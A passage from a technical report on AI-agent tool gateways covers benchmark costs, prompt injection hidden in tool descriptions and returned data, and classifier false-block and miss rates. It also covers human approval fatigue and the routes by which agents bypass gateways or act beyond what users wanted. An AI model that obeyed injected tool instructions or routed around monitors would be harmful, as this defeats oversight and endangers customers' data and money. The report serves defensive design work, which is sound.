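With GPT-5.4, the hierarchical gateways score slightly lower than the flattened ones at the smallest tool count and slightly higher at the largest. This is weak evidence that they are better, because each score comes from a single run of 150 tasks and has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. Most of the flattened gateways' decline also comes from Lunar, which still had its initial score of 89.3% with 1,000 added tools but fell to 78.0% at the largest tool count. AgentCore's final score was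 the same as its initial one, and agentgateway's was slightly higher. The results show fairly clearly that GPT-5.4 can ignore many irrelevant tools.

The differences in token use are much larger. With GPT-5.4, going from no added tools to 1,500 raised mean use per turn from 8,300 to 233,300 tokens for flattened gateways and from 9,100 to 12,600 for hierarchical ones. Mean task time rose from 20.8 to 64.1 seconds with flattened gateways and from 30.1 to 38.7 seconds with hierarchical ones. Searching makes hierarchical gateways slower when the list is short, but they became faster than flattened ones somewhere between 500 and 1,000 added tools.

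Hierarchical gateways also differ in speed. A single tool call took about 0.1 seconds through Bifrost and 0.2 through Strata, compared with 0.6 through the flattened gateways. A call through Enkrypt took 2.6 seconds, rising to 5.4 as the catalogue grew, because its discovery functions return long listings each time.

Adding a search function to a full tool list doesn't help. AgentCore offers search alongside its flattened list, and the agents used it in only 31 of 5,400 runs. They could already see the tools they needed, so they had little reason to search.

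### Why weaker models fail at searching

Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.1 in the Agents SDK lowered mean success by 12 percentage points with flattened gateways and by 38 with hierarchical ones. Enkrypt did worst, falling from 86.7% to 23.3%. It requires the agent to work through several layers of discovery, but GPT-5.1 often skipped them and called nonexistent tools with invented arguments. Enkrypt's design made this worse because its default function tries to return the whole tool list, which often times out when the list is long, and its descriptions include settings that are useless to an agent.

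GPT-5.1 skipped the search with Strata too. Bifrost requires the agent to write code, and GPT-5.1 often put a literal line break inside a string instead of an escaped one, so the gateway rejected the program.

The software around the model also made a large difference. When GPT-5.1 ran in OpenClaw instead of the Agents SDK, success rose with all seven gateways, reaching 63.3% with Enkrypt. An organisation that switches its agents to a cheaper model might therefore see many more failures with the same hierarchical gateway.

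### What a long list costs

The 1,500 added tools take up about 225,000 tokens per turn in a flattened list. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens, or $0.25 for cached tokens, which are those the system has kept from an earlier request with the same opening text. At these prices, the added descriptions cost $0.56 on the first turn and just under $0.06 on each later turn. Over ten turns, they would add about $1.07 to the cost of a task with caching and $5.63 without it. Even $1.07 is substantial for an agent handling a $40 refund. The hierarchical gateways' extra 3,500 tokens per turn would add about 9 cents over ten turns without caching.

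Caching only works while the opening text stays the same. OpenAI's developer guide *Tool search* warns that changing one tool's definition can invalidate the cached text. If a flattened gateway serves many teams, a change to one team's tool could cause every agent's next turn to be billed at full price. GatewayBench avoided this problem by using a fixed set of added tools in each setting.

Real tool descriptions may also be longer than those in GatewayBench, which average about 150 tokens each. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which 58 tools from five servers take up about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 each. Li and colleagues found that 120 of Alibaba Cloud's networking tools took more than 166,000 tokens with some models, or about 1,400 each. At that length, around 160 tools would use as many tokens as GatewayBench's 1,500 tools,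 though models count tokens differently.

With descriptions this long, the list may not fit into the model's context. Li and colleagues could fit 125 tools into the 200,000-token context of Claude Opus 4.5 and 774 into the million-token context of Gemini 3 Flash. As they added tools, the share of requests in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

### Malicious instructions in tools and in data

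GatewayBench includes attacks in the user's own request and indirect attacks, which hide instructions either in a tool, for instance in its description, or in the data that a tool returns. The type of gateway mattered only for instructions hidden in the tool itself.

For example, an attacker might control a currency converter whose description tells agents to send each customer's details to an outside address. The refund agent never needs to convert currency, but with a flattened gateway it reads this description on every turn, while with a hierarchical gateway it reads it only if a search returns the converter. If the attacker puts the same instruction in an emailed complaint, the agent reads it with either gateway, because handling the complaint requires reading it.

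The results with GPT-5.4 fit this explanation. Attacks planted in tools succeeded 45% to 54% of the time with flattened gateways, depending on how many tools the team had added, and about 31% of the time with hierarchical ones. For attacks planted in data, the success rates for the two types differed by no more than about 3 percentage points. Attacks in the user's request succeeded 44.2% of the time with flattened gateways and 44.7% with hierarchical ones.

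The search function doesn't explain all of the difference. Attacks planted in tools succeeded about 20% of the time with Bifrost, 33% with Strata and 41% with Enkrypt, although all three are hierarchical. Bifrost shortens tool descriptions to save tokens, and this shortening often cut off the malicious part. A flattened gateway that shortened its descriptions might gain some of the same protection, but GatewayBench did not test one.

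A low attack rate can also mean that the agent isn't capable enough to carry out the attacks. When GPT-5.1 ran in the Agents SDK, Enkrypt had the lowest attack rates of the seven gateways, at 15.3% for attacks in the user's request and 11.3% for indirect ones, but the agent completed only 23.3% of its ordinary tasks. Attacks, like ordinary tasks, require the agent to find and call the right tools, so an agent that can't issue refunds can't be made to issue a fraudulent one. With GPT-5.4, Enkrypt's success rate on ordinary tasks rose to 86.7%, and its attack rates rose to 46.7% and 38.0%.

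### The missing comparison

Besides relying on single runs, GatewayBench left the gateways in their default settings, which an experienced operator might improve, and tested GPT-5.4 only in the Agents SDK. OpenAI has since released stronger models and now uses GPT-6.2 Astra in the examples in its tool search guide. Newer models would probably handle both long tool lists and tool searches better, judging by the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4.

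The added tools were also easy to ignore because they were unrelated to the task. A real catalogue may contain two refund tools, one for each region. Anthropic lists choosing the wrong tool among the most common failures, especially when names are similar, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". It also states in its developer documentation that accuracy declines once a model has more than 30 to 50 tools loaded. But in GatewayBench, adding 500 tools had almost no effect on mean success with flattened gateways, most likely because the benchmark filtered out the confusing tools.

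The most important limit of GatewayBench is that every agent in it used a gateway. The study can help an organisation choose between gateways, but it doesn't measure how much having one raises or lowers task success.

Several studies are relevant, though none makes that comparison. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 direct access to 36 MCP servers for 250 tasks, letting the model search for tools cut total token use by 47% with no change in accuracy. In Anthropic's internal tests, searching for tools raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. GitHub cut the default tools in its coding assistant, Copilot, from 40 to 13 and added better ways of choosing among the rest, which improved success on two coding benchmarks. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gave agents the same tools either as a flat list or grouped by function,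 and the advantage of grouping increased as the list grew. The saving therefore comes from shorter lists, which an organisation can have with or without a gateway.

Other studies compare MCP with the command line, where an agent types commands instead of sending tool calls. Adopting a tool gateway often means moving agents from one to the other. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave agents the same abilities through both. On a simulated household benchmark, the small model Qwen3-14B needed 57.1 model calls per task with MCP and 46.9 with the command line. In another of the paper's comparisons, MCP cut calls from 14.2 to 9.6 and made each one shorter.

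*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested MCP and the command line on one software task and found three failures in 19 runs with each method. The MCP failures were more expensive, using 12.9% of the money spent on MCP runs, compared with 2.2% for the command line. The comparison is imperfect because only 6 of 21 runs with MCP tools attached used those tools exclusively. The choice of agent software affected costs more than the choice of method did, changing them by a factor of 5 to 28 even with no MCP tools attached. A proper test of a gateway would therefore have to keep the agent's software, model and permitted tools the same, and change only whether calls go through the gateway.

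### Tool features that gateways lose

Agent software increasingly searches for tools itself. OpenAI's models can do this, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the command-line version of Copilot do it by default. This could remove most of the cost of a flattened gateway, because the software receives the full list but gives the model only the descriptions it requests. The agents in GatewayBench evidently did not work this way, since their token use grew with the list.

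Merging many servers into one may make tool searches harder. OpenAI's tool search first shows the model only each server's name and description, and OpenAI recommends groups of fewer than ten tools. AWS's *Extending MCP support for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* (2026) promotes a single catalogue to replace 20 separate connections. If the agent's software treats that gateway as one server, the model may at first see only one name and one description for all the tools behind it.

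A model gateway can also stop tool search from working. Before version 2.1.304, Claude Code turned tool search off by default behind other companies' gateways because, according to Anthropic, most of them did not forward the data the feature needs. Claude Code now tries tool search first. If the gateway rejects the request, Claude Code retries without it and loads every MCP tool's description at the start. The agent keeps working, so the operator may notice only the higher cost.

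According to Anthropic's guide for gateway operators, many newer features need both a label in the request's header and a matching field in its body. The request fails if a gateway removes only the label, but if it removes both, the feature turns off without an error. Rewriting the body can also break the match, so Anthropic tells operators to "inspect without modifying". That advice conflicts with a gateway's job of removing sensitive data.

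Anthropic also asks operators to forward labels and fields that the gateway doesn't recognise. A gateway that forwards only known ones will break new features for a while when they appear, but forwarding unknown ones lets through content that nobody has reviewed, which goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults.

Tool gateways can also lose features. An MCP tool can come with annotations describing its behaviour, such as whether repeating a call is safe. If the gateway drops that annotation and a refund call times out, the agent can't tell whether trying again might pay the customer twice. Zuplo's *MCP Server*, a guide to another commercial gateway, lists annotations among the details that the gateway leaves out for agents using old versions of MCP. TrueFoundry's commercial gateway forwards protocol extensions unchanged when an agent connects to a single server, but when it merges several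 servers into one, it uses an internal program that supports MCP only up to the November 2025 version.

Some tools need input from the user in the middle of a call, for instance which of two cards to refund. AWS's gateway can pass these requests on if the operator has turned on sessions and streaming. The July 2026 version of MCP handles them without a stored session.

The gateway's copy of the tool list can also be out of date. According to AWS's *MCP servers targets*, AWS's gateway stores each server's list by default and needs an explicit update when a tool changes, which can take several minutes for a large catalogue. If the payment team makes "reason for refund" a required field, the refund agent may keep sending calls without it until someone runs the update. AWS also offers a mode that fetches the current list from the server each time, but it doesn't work with AWS's tool search.

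These losses vary from product to product, and nobody seems to have measured how much they reduce task success. In *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols*, Gaikwad (2026) examined 12 gateways and similar products in early 2026 and found that no two could be swapped without changing the agent's or the server's configuration. Gaikwad attributes this to the lack of any specification for how such products should behave, and proposes one that would require most gateways to forward servers' questions and progress reports. The proposal is a draft with no official standing, so for now an organisation has to test which features its gateway passes on.

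## Wrongly blocked actions and how people avoid the gateway

A gateway that wrongly blocks one legitimate action in 200 will interrupt about two in five tasks of 100 actions. Someone then has to decide which blocks were mistakes, and nearly all of them are, because harmful actions are rare. People who get review requests all day tend to approve them without reading, write rules that stop the requests, or bypass the gateway. Researchers described the same habits in offices and hospitals years before AI agents existed.

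### How often a false block interrupts a task

If a gateway wrongly blocks each legitimate action with probability f, the probability that it interrupts a task of n actions at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a gateway wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate actions, and these blocks are independent, a 100-action task has a 39% chance of being interrupted at least once, and a 200-action task has a 63% chance. To interrupt only 5% of 100-action tasks, the gateway would need a false-block rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

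The formula assumes that false blocks occur independently, but they cluster, as slow calls do, because a rule that wrongly blocks one action will also block similar ones. AWS's example rule, which stops refunds of exactly $500, would repeatedly block an agent for a shop that sells $500 phones but never affect one for a shop that sells lamps. The average number of false blocks per task is still n × f, which here is one for every two tasks.

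### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that one action in 100,000 is harmful, and that the gateway detects 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it will on average flag 0.9 harmful ones and 500 legitimate ones, so about one alert in 560 is real. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of actions that are harmful and d is the share of those that the gateway detects.

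Better detection hardly raises the share of alerts that are real. Even if the gateway caught every harmful action, only about one alert in 500 would be real. Cutting the false block rate to 0.05% would help much more, since one alert in 57 would then be real. The share also depends heavily on p, the fraction of actions that are harmful, which an organisation can only guess. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, about one alert in six or seven would be real.

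With the original figures, a shared gateway that handles a million tool calls a day would flag nine harmful actions and 5,000 legitimate ones. At one minute per alert, reviewing a day's alerts would take about 83 hours. That is full-time work for ten people, each of whom would see roughly one harmful action a day.

### Error rates of classifiers in use

The companies that make coding agents have published the best figures on how often such checks go wrong in practice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports tests of the two-stage classifier that checks its agent's actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%. Adding the slower second stage cut the rate to 0.4%. By the formula above, almost every task of 100 actions would have at least one false block at a rate of 8.5%, and a third would at 0.4%.

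The second stage also lets more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, for instance by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. The first stage missed 6.6% of them and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the full system missed 5.7%.

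In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the tool calls, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A tool gateway that receives only the call also lacks the user's messages, so its AI monitor may well have a false-block rate above 0.4%.

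Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI reviewer approved 99.1% of test requests that the company's own employees had approved, which suggests a false-block rate of up to 0.9%. The rate may be lower, since the employees may have approved some requests they should have refused. If actions inside the sandbox are included, rejections make up only 0.07% of the total, so such rates are comparable only when developers count the same kinds of actions. On artificial test cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data.

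The damage a false block does depends on what the agent can do next. Anthropic's agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user, or ends the task if no user is present. If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of any three consecutive actions all being falsely blocked would be one in 16 million. So when this limit stops a task, the likely cause is a classifier repeating one mistake or an agent that keeps trying something harmful. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, the agent found a safer alternative after four of the seven rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

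A coding agent can often reach the same result in several ways, but the retailer's refund agent has only one refund tool. If the gateway wrongly blocks a call to that tool, the customer has to wait for a person. The coding figures therefore probably understate how disruptive false blocks are for agents with few tools.

Anthropic reports that at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions from mid-May 2026. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so false blocks interrupted fewer sessions than that.

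### Approving without looking

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If only one action in 100,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful person would approve 99.999% of actions. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests, but people may reject a plan because they would rather do the work differently.

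Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to use the agent in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

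The testers had no files of their own to lose, so people protecting real work might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the comparison, because it was making the classifier the default. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people learn from many harmless requests that reading them wastes time.

If a gateway flags 90% of harmful actions and refers each one to a person who refuses 13.6% of them, the two steps together stop about 12% of harmful actions. After a long run of requests, when the person refuses only 5%, they would stop less than 5%. The audit log would show that a person had approved the flagged actions that went through. A gateway that blocked everything it flagged would stop 90% of harmful actions, but it would also stop all the legitimate actions it flagged.

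Data from real sessions show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier made the decisions. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

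Many users go further and stop the permission requests from appearing. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the agent's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed every command and another 43% allowed anything written in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off altogether.

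Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules at OpenAI, where users presumably know the risks better than most people. A "sizable minority" of them had allowed every command that starts with "python", and one settings file gave the agent standing permission to launch another copy of itself with its restrictions off.

Employees usually can't edit a gateway's rules in this way. If the gateway keeps stopping their agents, they can ask an administrator to loosen the rules, put up with the interruptions, or bypass the gateway.

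### What research on workarounds found

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed how complying would help or hurt both themselves and the company. The paper compares their willingness to comply to a financial budget. People follow the rules up to a point and then comply less, so the paper advises organisations to use the budget where compliance matters most. A retailer that requires approval for every order lookup is using up patience its employees will need for refunds. Seventeen interviews can support the general idea, but they can't show how large the budget is.

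A larger study at one multinational company found that people who avoid the rules often care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews with employees in the US and UK. Of these employees, 108 said they actively protected the information they handled. But 53 had found a security mechanism blocking their work, and 43 had responded with a workaround that the rules did not provide for. One had learned to ask outside senders to change a document's file extension to get it past the company's filter. The paper calls these workarounds "shadow security".

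Slowness was another common reason for workarounds, and the delay a gateway adds can have the same effect. Prescribed procedures slowed down the work of 47 employees, and 38 devised their own solutions because IT support took too long. Thirteen employees described people using colleagues' accounts. In one team, a new member used other people's logins for about four months and received their own access to the systems only shortly before leaving.

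Something similar could easily happen with a gateway. A developer whose agent is waiting for permission to use a tool might borrow the key of an agent that already has permission. The gateway would then log the calls under the wrong agent's name, and an administrator who withdrew the key would stop both agents.

Managers at the company often went along with the workarounds because they also cared more about productivity. Many employees learned what was acceptable from their manager or colleagues, and none of the three managers interviewed had received any security training. Eight employees said nobody seemed to take notice when they reported security problems. Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that an absence of complaints doesn't show that a security measure is working. The participants volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so the counts are better evidence of which problems exist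 than of how common they are.

Hospitals offer a closer comparison, because many check each dose of medicine much as a gateway checks each tool call. A nurse scans the bar codes on the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares them with the prescription. If they don't match, the nurse can correct the mismatch or override the alert and give a reason. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied such systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed and shadowed nurses at two of the hospitals, interviewed staff at all five, attended staff meetings, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of possible failures, and examined a month of override logs from four hospitals.

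The nurses overrode the check for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. In more than three-quarters of the medication overrides, the recorded reason was that the code would not scan. In most of the others, the label was damaged or missing, or the medicine had no usable code. Sometimes another label covered the bar code. Most overrides therefore happened because the check failed to work, not because a nurse disagreed with its result. A gateway can fail in the same way, for instance when an identity token has expired or a field is in the wrong format.

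Koppel and colleagues identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes. Some workarounds did not appear in the override logs. For example, nurses attached copies of patients' wristband codes to carts, doorjambs or their own belt rings, and scanned the copies. The system then recorded a correct check even if the nurse was standing next to a different patient. This is more dangerous than an override because the record shows no sign of a problem. The researchers found no malice in any of the workarounds.

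The check was still useful. In a later one-year period, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change the medicine or the patient, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. A rough comparison with the earlier logs suggests about 20 overrides for each alert that led to a change.

Override logs also miss many workarounds. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* used data from four Dutch hospitals, where observers watched nurses from 2014 to 2016 without revealing what they were looking for. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a website on hospital safety, 62.7% of almost 6,000 administrations involved at least one workaround. Different hospitals and definitions may explain part of the gap between this figure and the 10.3%, but an organisation that measures avoidance only from its gateway's logs will probably underestimate it.

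### Surveys of unapproved AI tools

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many tool calls bypass gateways. The nearest evidence is surveys on the use of unapproved AI tools at work, and companies with something to sell paid for most of those surveys.

The most informative survey is Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*. Okta sells software that controls who and what can log in to company systems, including AI agents. It commissioned the research firm Apprize360 to question 492 knowledge workers and 292 executives in seven countries in March 2026. Of the workers, 52% had used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from their IT or security team, and 24% did so regularly. Meanwhile, 90% of the executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organisation was using.

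Okta also asked why people used unapproved tools. The most common reasons were that using their own accounts was easier (80%) and that their team already used the tool and considered it normal (78%). The approval process was too slow or difficult for 57%, and 49% said the approved tools did not meet their needs. Only 6% didn't know they needed approval, so reminding people of the rule would probably change little. Employees gave Kirlappos and colleagues very similar answers more than a decade earlier.

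The 52% is probably too high for the workforce as a whole, because the survey included only workers who had used AI in the previous three months. The figures for individual countries are even less certain. Okta reports 67% for the US and 32% for Germany, but only about a tenth of the respondents were in Germany, or roughly 50 workers if both groups had the same mix of countries.

Other surveys give very different totals. Lenovo, which sells computers and AI services, surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026. Up to a third used AI without oversight from their IT department, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* (2026). The careers website Resume Now surveyed 1,020 employees in May 2026, and 76% had used AI tools they had found themselves, according to HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer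 guidance, data shows* (2026). But 41% of them had received no tools, training or guidance from their employer, so many may not have been breaking any rule. The total depends heavily on whether the question is about tools the employer has not approved, does not oversee or did not supply.

BlackFog, which sells protection against data theft, surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026). In the survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed (TechIntelPro, *Shadow AI Risks Rise*, 2026).

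All these surveys cover AI tools in general, including chatbots that take no actions. They show that many employees will avoid an official route they find inconvenient, but not how many would connect an agent directly to a company database.

### Trying out rules in log-only mode

Running a new rule in log-only mode reveals which actions it would wrongly block before it interrupts anyone. If AWS's refund rule ran this way for a month, someone could find the refunds it would have wrongly stopped in the log and correct the rule.

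PayPal's model gateway always tracks usage, Sasidharan and colleagues explain, and a separate switch determines whether limits take effect. In log-only mode, users and administrators can still see how close each person is to a limit. Administrators can also test a draft limit against recorded spending, which is important because a new limit applies to the whole current period. If someone turned on a monthly cap on the 20th without testing it, everyone who had already spent more than the cap would lose access immediately. For larger changes, PayPal runs pilots in which small groups try new limits or models for a fixed period.

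The paper doesn't report how many false blocks this prevented. A spending limit is easier to test than a judgement about harm, because the gateway can count money exactly. For an AI monitor, someone has to examine each action it would have blocked and decide whether it was legitimate. A fairly small trial is enough to estimate the false-block rate. If a monitor flags no legitimate action in N independent calls, the organisation can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/N, so 6,000 such calls would show a rate below about 0.05%.

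The same trial would reveal almost nothing about detection, because if one action in 100,000 is harmful, the chance of seeing a harmful action among 6,000 calls is about 6%. Measuring detection requires staged attacks. Real attacks also get through while a rule is in log-only mode, so existing rules should stay in force until the new one is ready. PayPal did this when it replaced the software that evaluates its policies. It ran the old and new versions side by side and checked that they reached the same decisions.

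### Making the approved route easier

A gateway can warn users before some blocks. On PayPal's gateway, a typical rule sends one warning email when a user reaches 90% of a spending allowance and blocks further use at 100%. Users' coding tools can also show how much of the allowance is left and when it resets. The block can be limited to certain models, so someone who has used up the budget for an expensive model can continue with a cheaper one.

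This approach works for limits that people reach gradually, such as the total a refund agent may pay out in a day, but not for a single action that looks harmful, which comes without advance notice. Too many warnings also cause the workarounds they are meant to prevent. Koppel and colleagues found scanners that beeped for almost every function, so nurses could confuse an alarm with a confirmation. They also found that staff muted the alarms because they might disturb patients.

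Faster approval of new tools addresses a reason that more than half of Okta's respondents gave for using unapproved ones. PayPal lets developers request a larger allowance through a self-service process, and the increase expires automatically. Business unit managers can propose changes to their unit's limits. Nobody may approve their own request, and anyone who rejects one has to explain why. PayPal doesn't report how long approvals take or whether the process reduced unapproved use.

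Rushing could turn these approvals into a formality too. But an organisation approves new tools far less often than an agent calls them, so reviewers have more time for each decision. Anthropic's users reject plans far more often than single actions, perhaps because they give more thought to larger and rarer questions. A retailer might therefore get more from one careful review of what the refund agent is allowed to do than from a permission request for every refund.

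The most widely supported remedy is to make the approved route the most convenient one. Koppel and colleagues write that "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". Okta, which sells products for this purpose, gives the same advice. OpenAI's experience offers some evidence that this works. By April 2026, most internal use of its desktop coding agent, measured in tokens, went through the AI reviewer, which rarely interrupts people. OpenAI doesn't say how many of those users had previously worked with all restrictions off. Gusto adopted Anthropic's classifier because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off.

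PayPal already had hundreds of applications in production, so it made its new gateway easy to adopt by ruling out any plan that required every team to update its application. It first put the new gateway's proxy in front of the existing service, which kept working. It then moved logins, credentials, format translation, spending limits and policy into the new system one at a time, behind the same entry point. No team had to change its integration, and Sasidharan and colleagues observed no regressions during the monitored rollout.

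This migration was possible because PayPal's applications already used a common entry point. A company whose agents connect directly to their tools doesn't have one. It has to change each agent's configuration and then withdraw the old credentials, since an agent with a working key can keep using the old route. The paper shows how to replace a gateway without driving people away from it, but it is weaker evidence about how to introduce the first one.

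### Where bans and blocks are still needed

Making the gateway convenient has no effect on someone who intends to do harm, or on an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. It is also not enough where a single unchecked action could cause irreversible damage. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that its coding agent's low-risk everyday actions should be frictionless, while higher-risk ones should stop for review. The agent's sandbox sets fixed limits on where it can write and whether it can reach the network. When a use case requires a scan for sensitive data, PayPal's gateway doesn't send the request if the scan can't be completed.

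Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. A user who still wants to do it has to leave the automatic mode or run the command by hand, so the rule restricts the agent but not the person. A tool gateway can restrict both if it holds the only copy of a credential. For example, if only the gateway has the payment system's key, an employee tired of waiting for refund approvals can't pay the customer directly.

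Kirlappos and colleagues warn that technical barriers that an organisation refuses to change may prevent workarounds but leave employees resentful and make them resist other security rules. Blocking an AI service on the company's network also doesn't stop an employee from typing customer data into it on a personal phone, where the company can't see it. Blocking outside services is therefore more likely to work once employees have an approved alternative that meets their needs.

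Some blocks should have an official override. The hospitals let nurses give a medicine without a successful scan because a patient might need it urgently, and the recorded reasons showed which labels and scanners needed attention. A gateway could likewise let a named person override blocks on actions that can be reversed later. For large payments or data leaving the company, an override should at least require a second person, since one tired reviewer is likely to approve whatever appears on the screen. The network should also prevent agents from directly reaching the systems that handle these actions, because an agent may find a path around the gateway that no employee intended.

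## Actions the gateway does not see or cannot judge

A gateway checks only the calls that reach it, and agents often have other ways to act. Even a harmful call that reaches the gateway may look legitimate, because a request rarely shows its purpose or full effect. An organisation can prevent or detect many of the calls that bypass the gateway by blocking other network routes, keeping keys at the gateway and comparing logs, though each measure has drawbacks. It is harder to tell at the gateway what effect a request will have.

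### Actions that take another route

An MCP gateway handles the MCP calls that agents send to it. Agents can also act in other ways:

- Code in the agent's own environment: a coding agent can write a program and run it on the machine where it works.
- Browser use: an agent that clicks and types on a website produces ordinary web traffic, not tool calls.
- Locally installed tools: AuthZed, which sells access-control software, points out that an MCP server on the agent's own machine may produce no network traffic for a gateway to intercept.
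- Keys held outside the gateway: an agent with its own key to a service can contact that service directly.
- Work passed to other agents: the second agent may have different tools, and its calls may not go through a gateway.

A single agent may take several kinds of action in one task. The model in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) chooses among desktop input, browser actions, local functions and MCP tools through a common interface. Some of these run beside the agent and others near a remote application. An MCP gateway would normally receive only the MCP calls.

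Fishner's *Your MCP Gateway Can't See Most of What Your Agent Does* describes a coding agent that opens a pull request with a command-line program, contacts a web service directly, and then runs a script it has just written. All three actions reach outside services, but none is an MCP call, so an MCP gateway does not see them. Fishner sells a rival kind of gateway, which handles all of an agent's web traffic, and the article gives no measurements. Its advice to count one's own traffic for a day is still sensible.

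An agent may bypass the gateway without bad intent, because the gateway blocked one route to its goal and another was available. Employees also bypass inconvenient controls.

Even a gateway's designer can overestimate how much it covers. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway built into the core of an operating system so that agents cannot avoid it. The paper's first version claimed that the gateway checked all 123 paths from agents to the system. A later count found 59 paths, of which the gateway checked 43, and the author withdrew the claim. An organisation that adds a gateway to agents it already runs is unlikely to count its paths more accurately.

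### How coverage limits detection

If a share c of harmful actions passes through the gateway, and the gateway catches a share d of those, it catches

c × d

of all harmful actions. With 80% coverage and 90% detection, that is 72%. Even a perfect monitor would catch only 80%. Improving detection from 90% to 99% would raise the total from 72% to 79%, while improving coverage from 80% to 95% would raise it to about 86%.

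Catching an action doesn't always mean stopping it, because a person who reviews it may approve it anyway.

The formula depends on the share of harmful actions that pass through the gateway, which may be very different from the share of all actions that do. A retailer might route 80% of its agents' actions through the gateway, but most of those could be routine order lookups. Harmful actions may be concentrated on the unchecked routes, for instance because those routes include the most flexible tools, such as running code. If only 30% of harmful actions pass through the gateway, it catches 27% of all harmful actions at the same 90% detection rate.

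This also limits how much the retailer can infer from a clean log. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent did something harmful last month. If the gateway had a 72% chance of catching it, a clean log lowers that estimate to about 3%. If the gateway saw only 20% of harmful actions, it had an 18% chance of catching it, and a clean log lowers the estimate only to about 8%. Both estimates ignore false alarms.

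The retailer cannot tell from the log which figure applies, because it contains only calls that reached the gateway. Until someone measures coverage another way, a clean log is weak evidence of safe behaviour. A longer log doesn't necessarily help. If five harmful actions each had an independent 72% chance of detection, the chance of missing all five would be about 0.2%. But if they all came from one program that bypasses the gateway, the log would stay clean no matter how many there were.

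### What a request leaves out

The refund agent's request may contain little more than an order number and an amount, which leaves at least three ways for a harmful action to pass through the gateway.

A permitted tool can receive a harmful argument. Podala Narasimha gives the example of a tool that changes how many copies of a service are running. Setting the number to two may be routine, but setting it to zero shuts the service down. A rule can forbid zero or cap refunds, but if the agent refunds $40 on the wrong customer's order, the tool, amount and order number are all valid. The gateway could catch this by looking up who placed the order, which takes another query and rule. It still could not check whether the item arrived broken. The customer's email may also have misled the agent. Zheng and colleagues note that a gateway governs which tools an agent sees but not what data those tools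 return.

Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Suppose the refund agent returns the $40, a second agent sends a replacement lamp, and a third tells the customer to keep the broken one. Each is a reasonable response to the complaint, but together they give the customer a free lamp. A rule that checks earlier actions in the same session would miss this if each agent had its own session.

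*The Agent in the Middle* (2026), a study of how AI agents affect attacks on websites, describes a real test of this kind. A user's request specified only the last step of a product return. The agent looked up the order and started the return before taking that step, and the shop issued a credit. The last step alone produced no credit. The interface allowed every step, so checking each call separately would have found nothing to block. Only 1 of the 40 successful attacks in the study worked this way.

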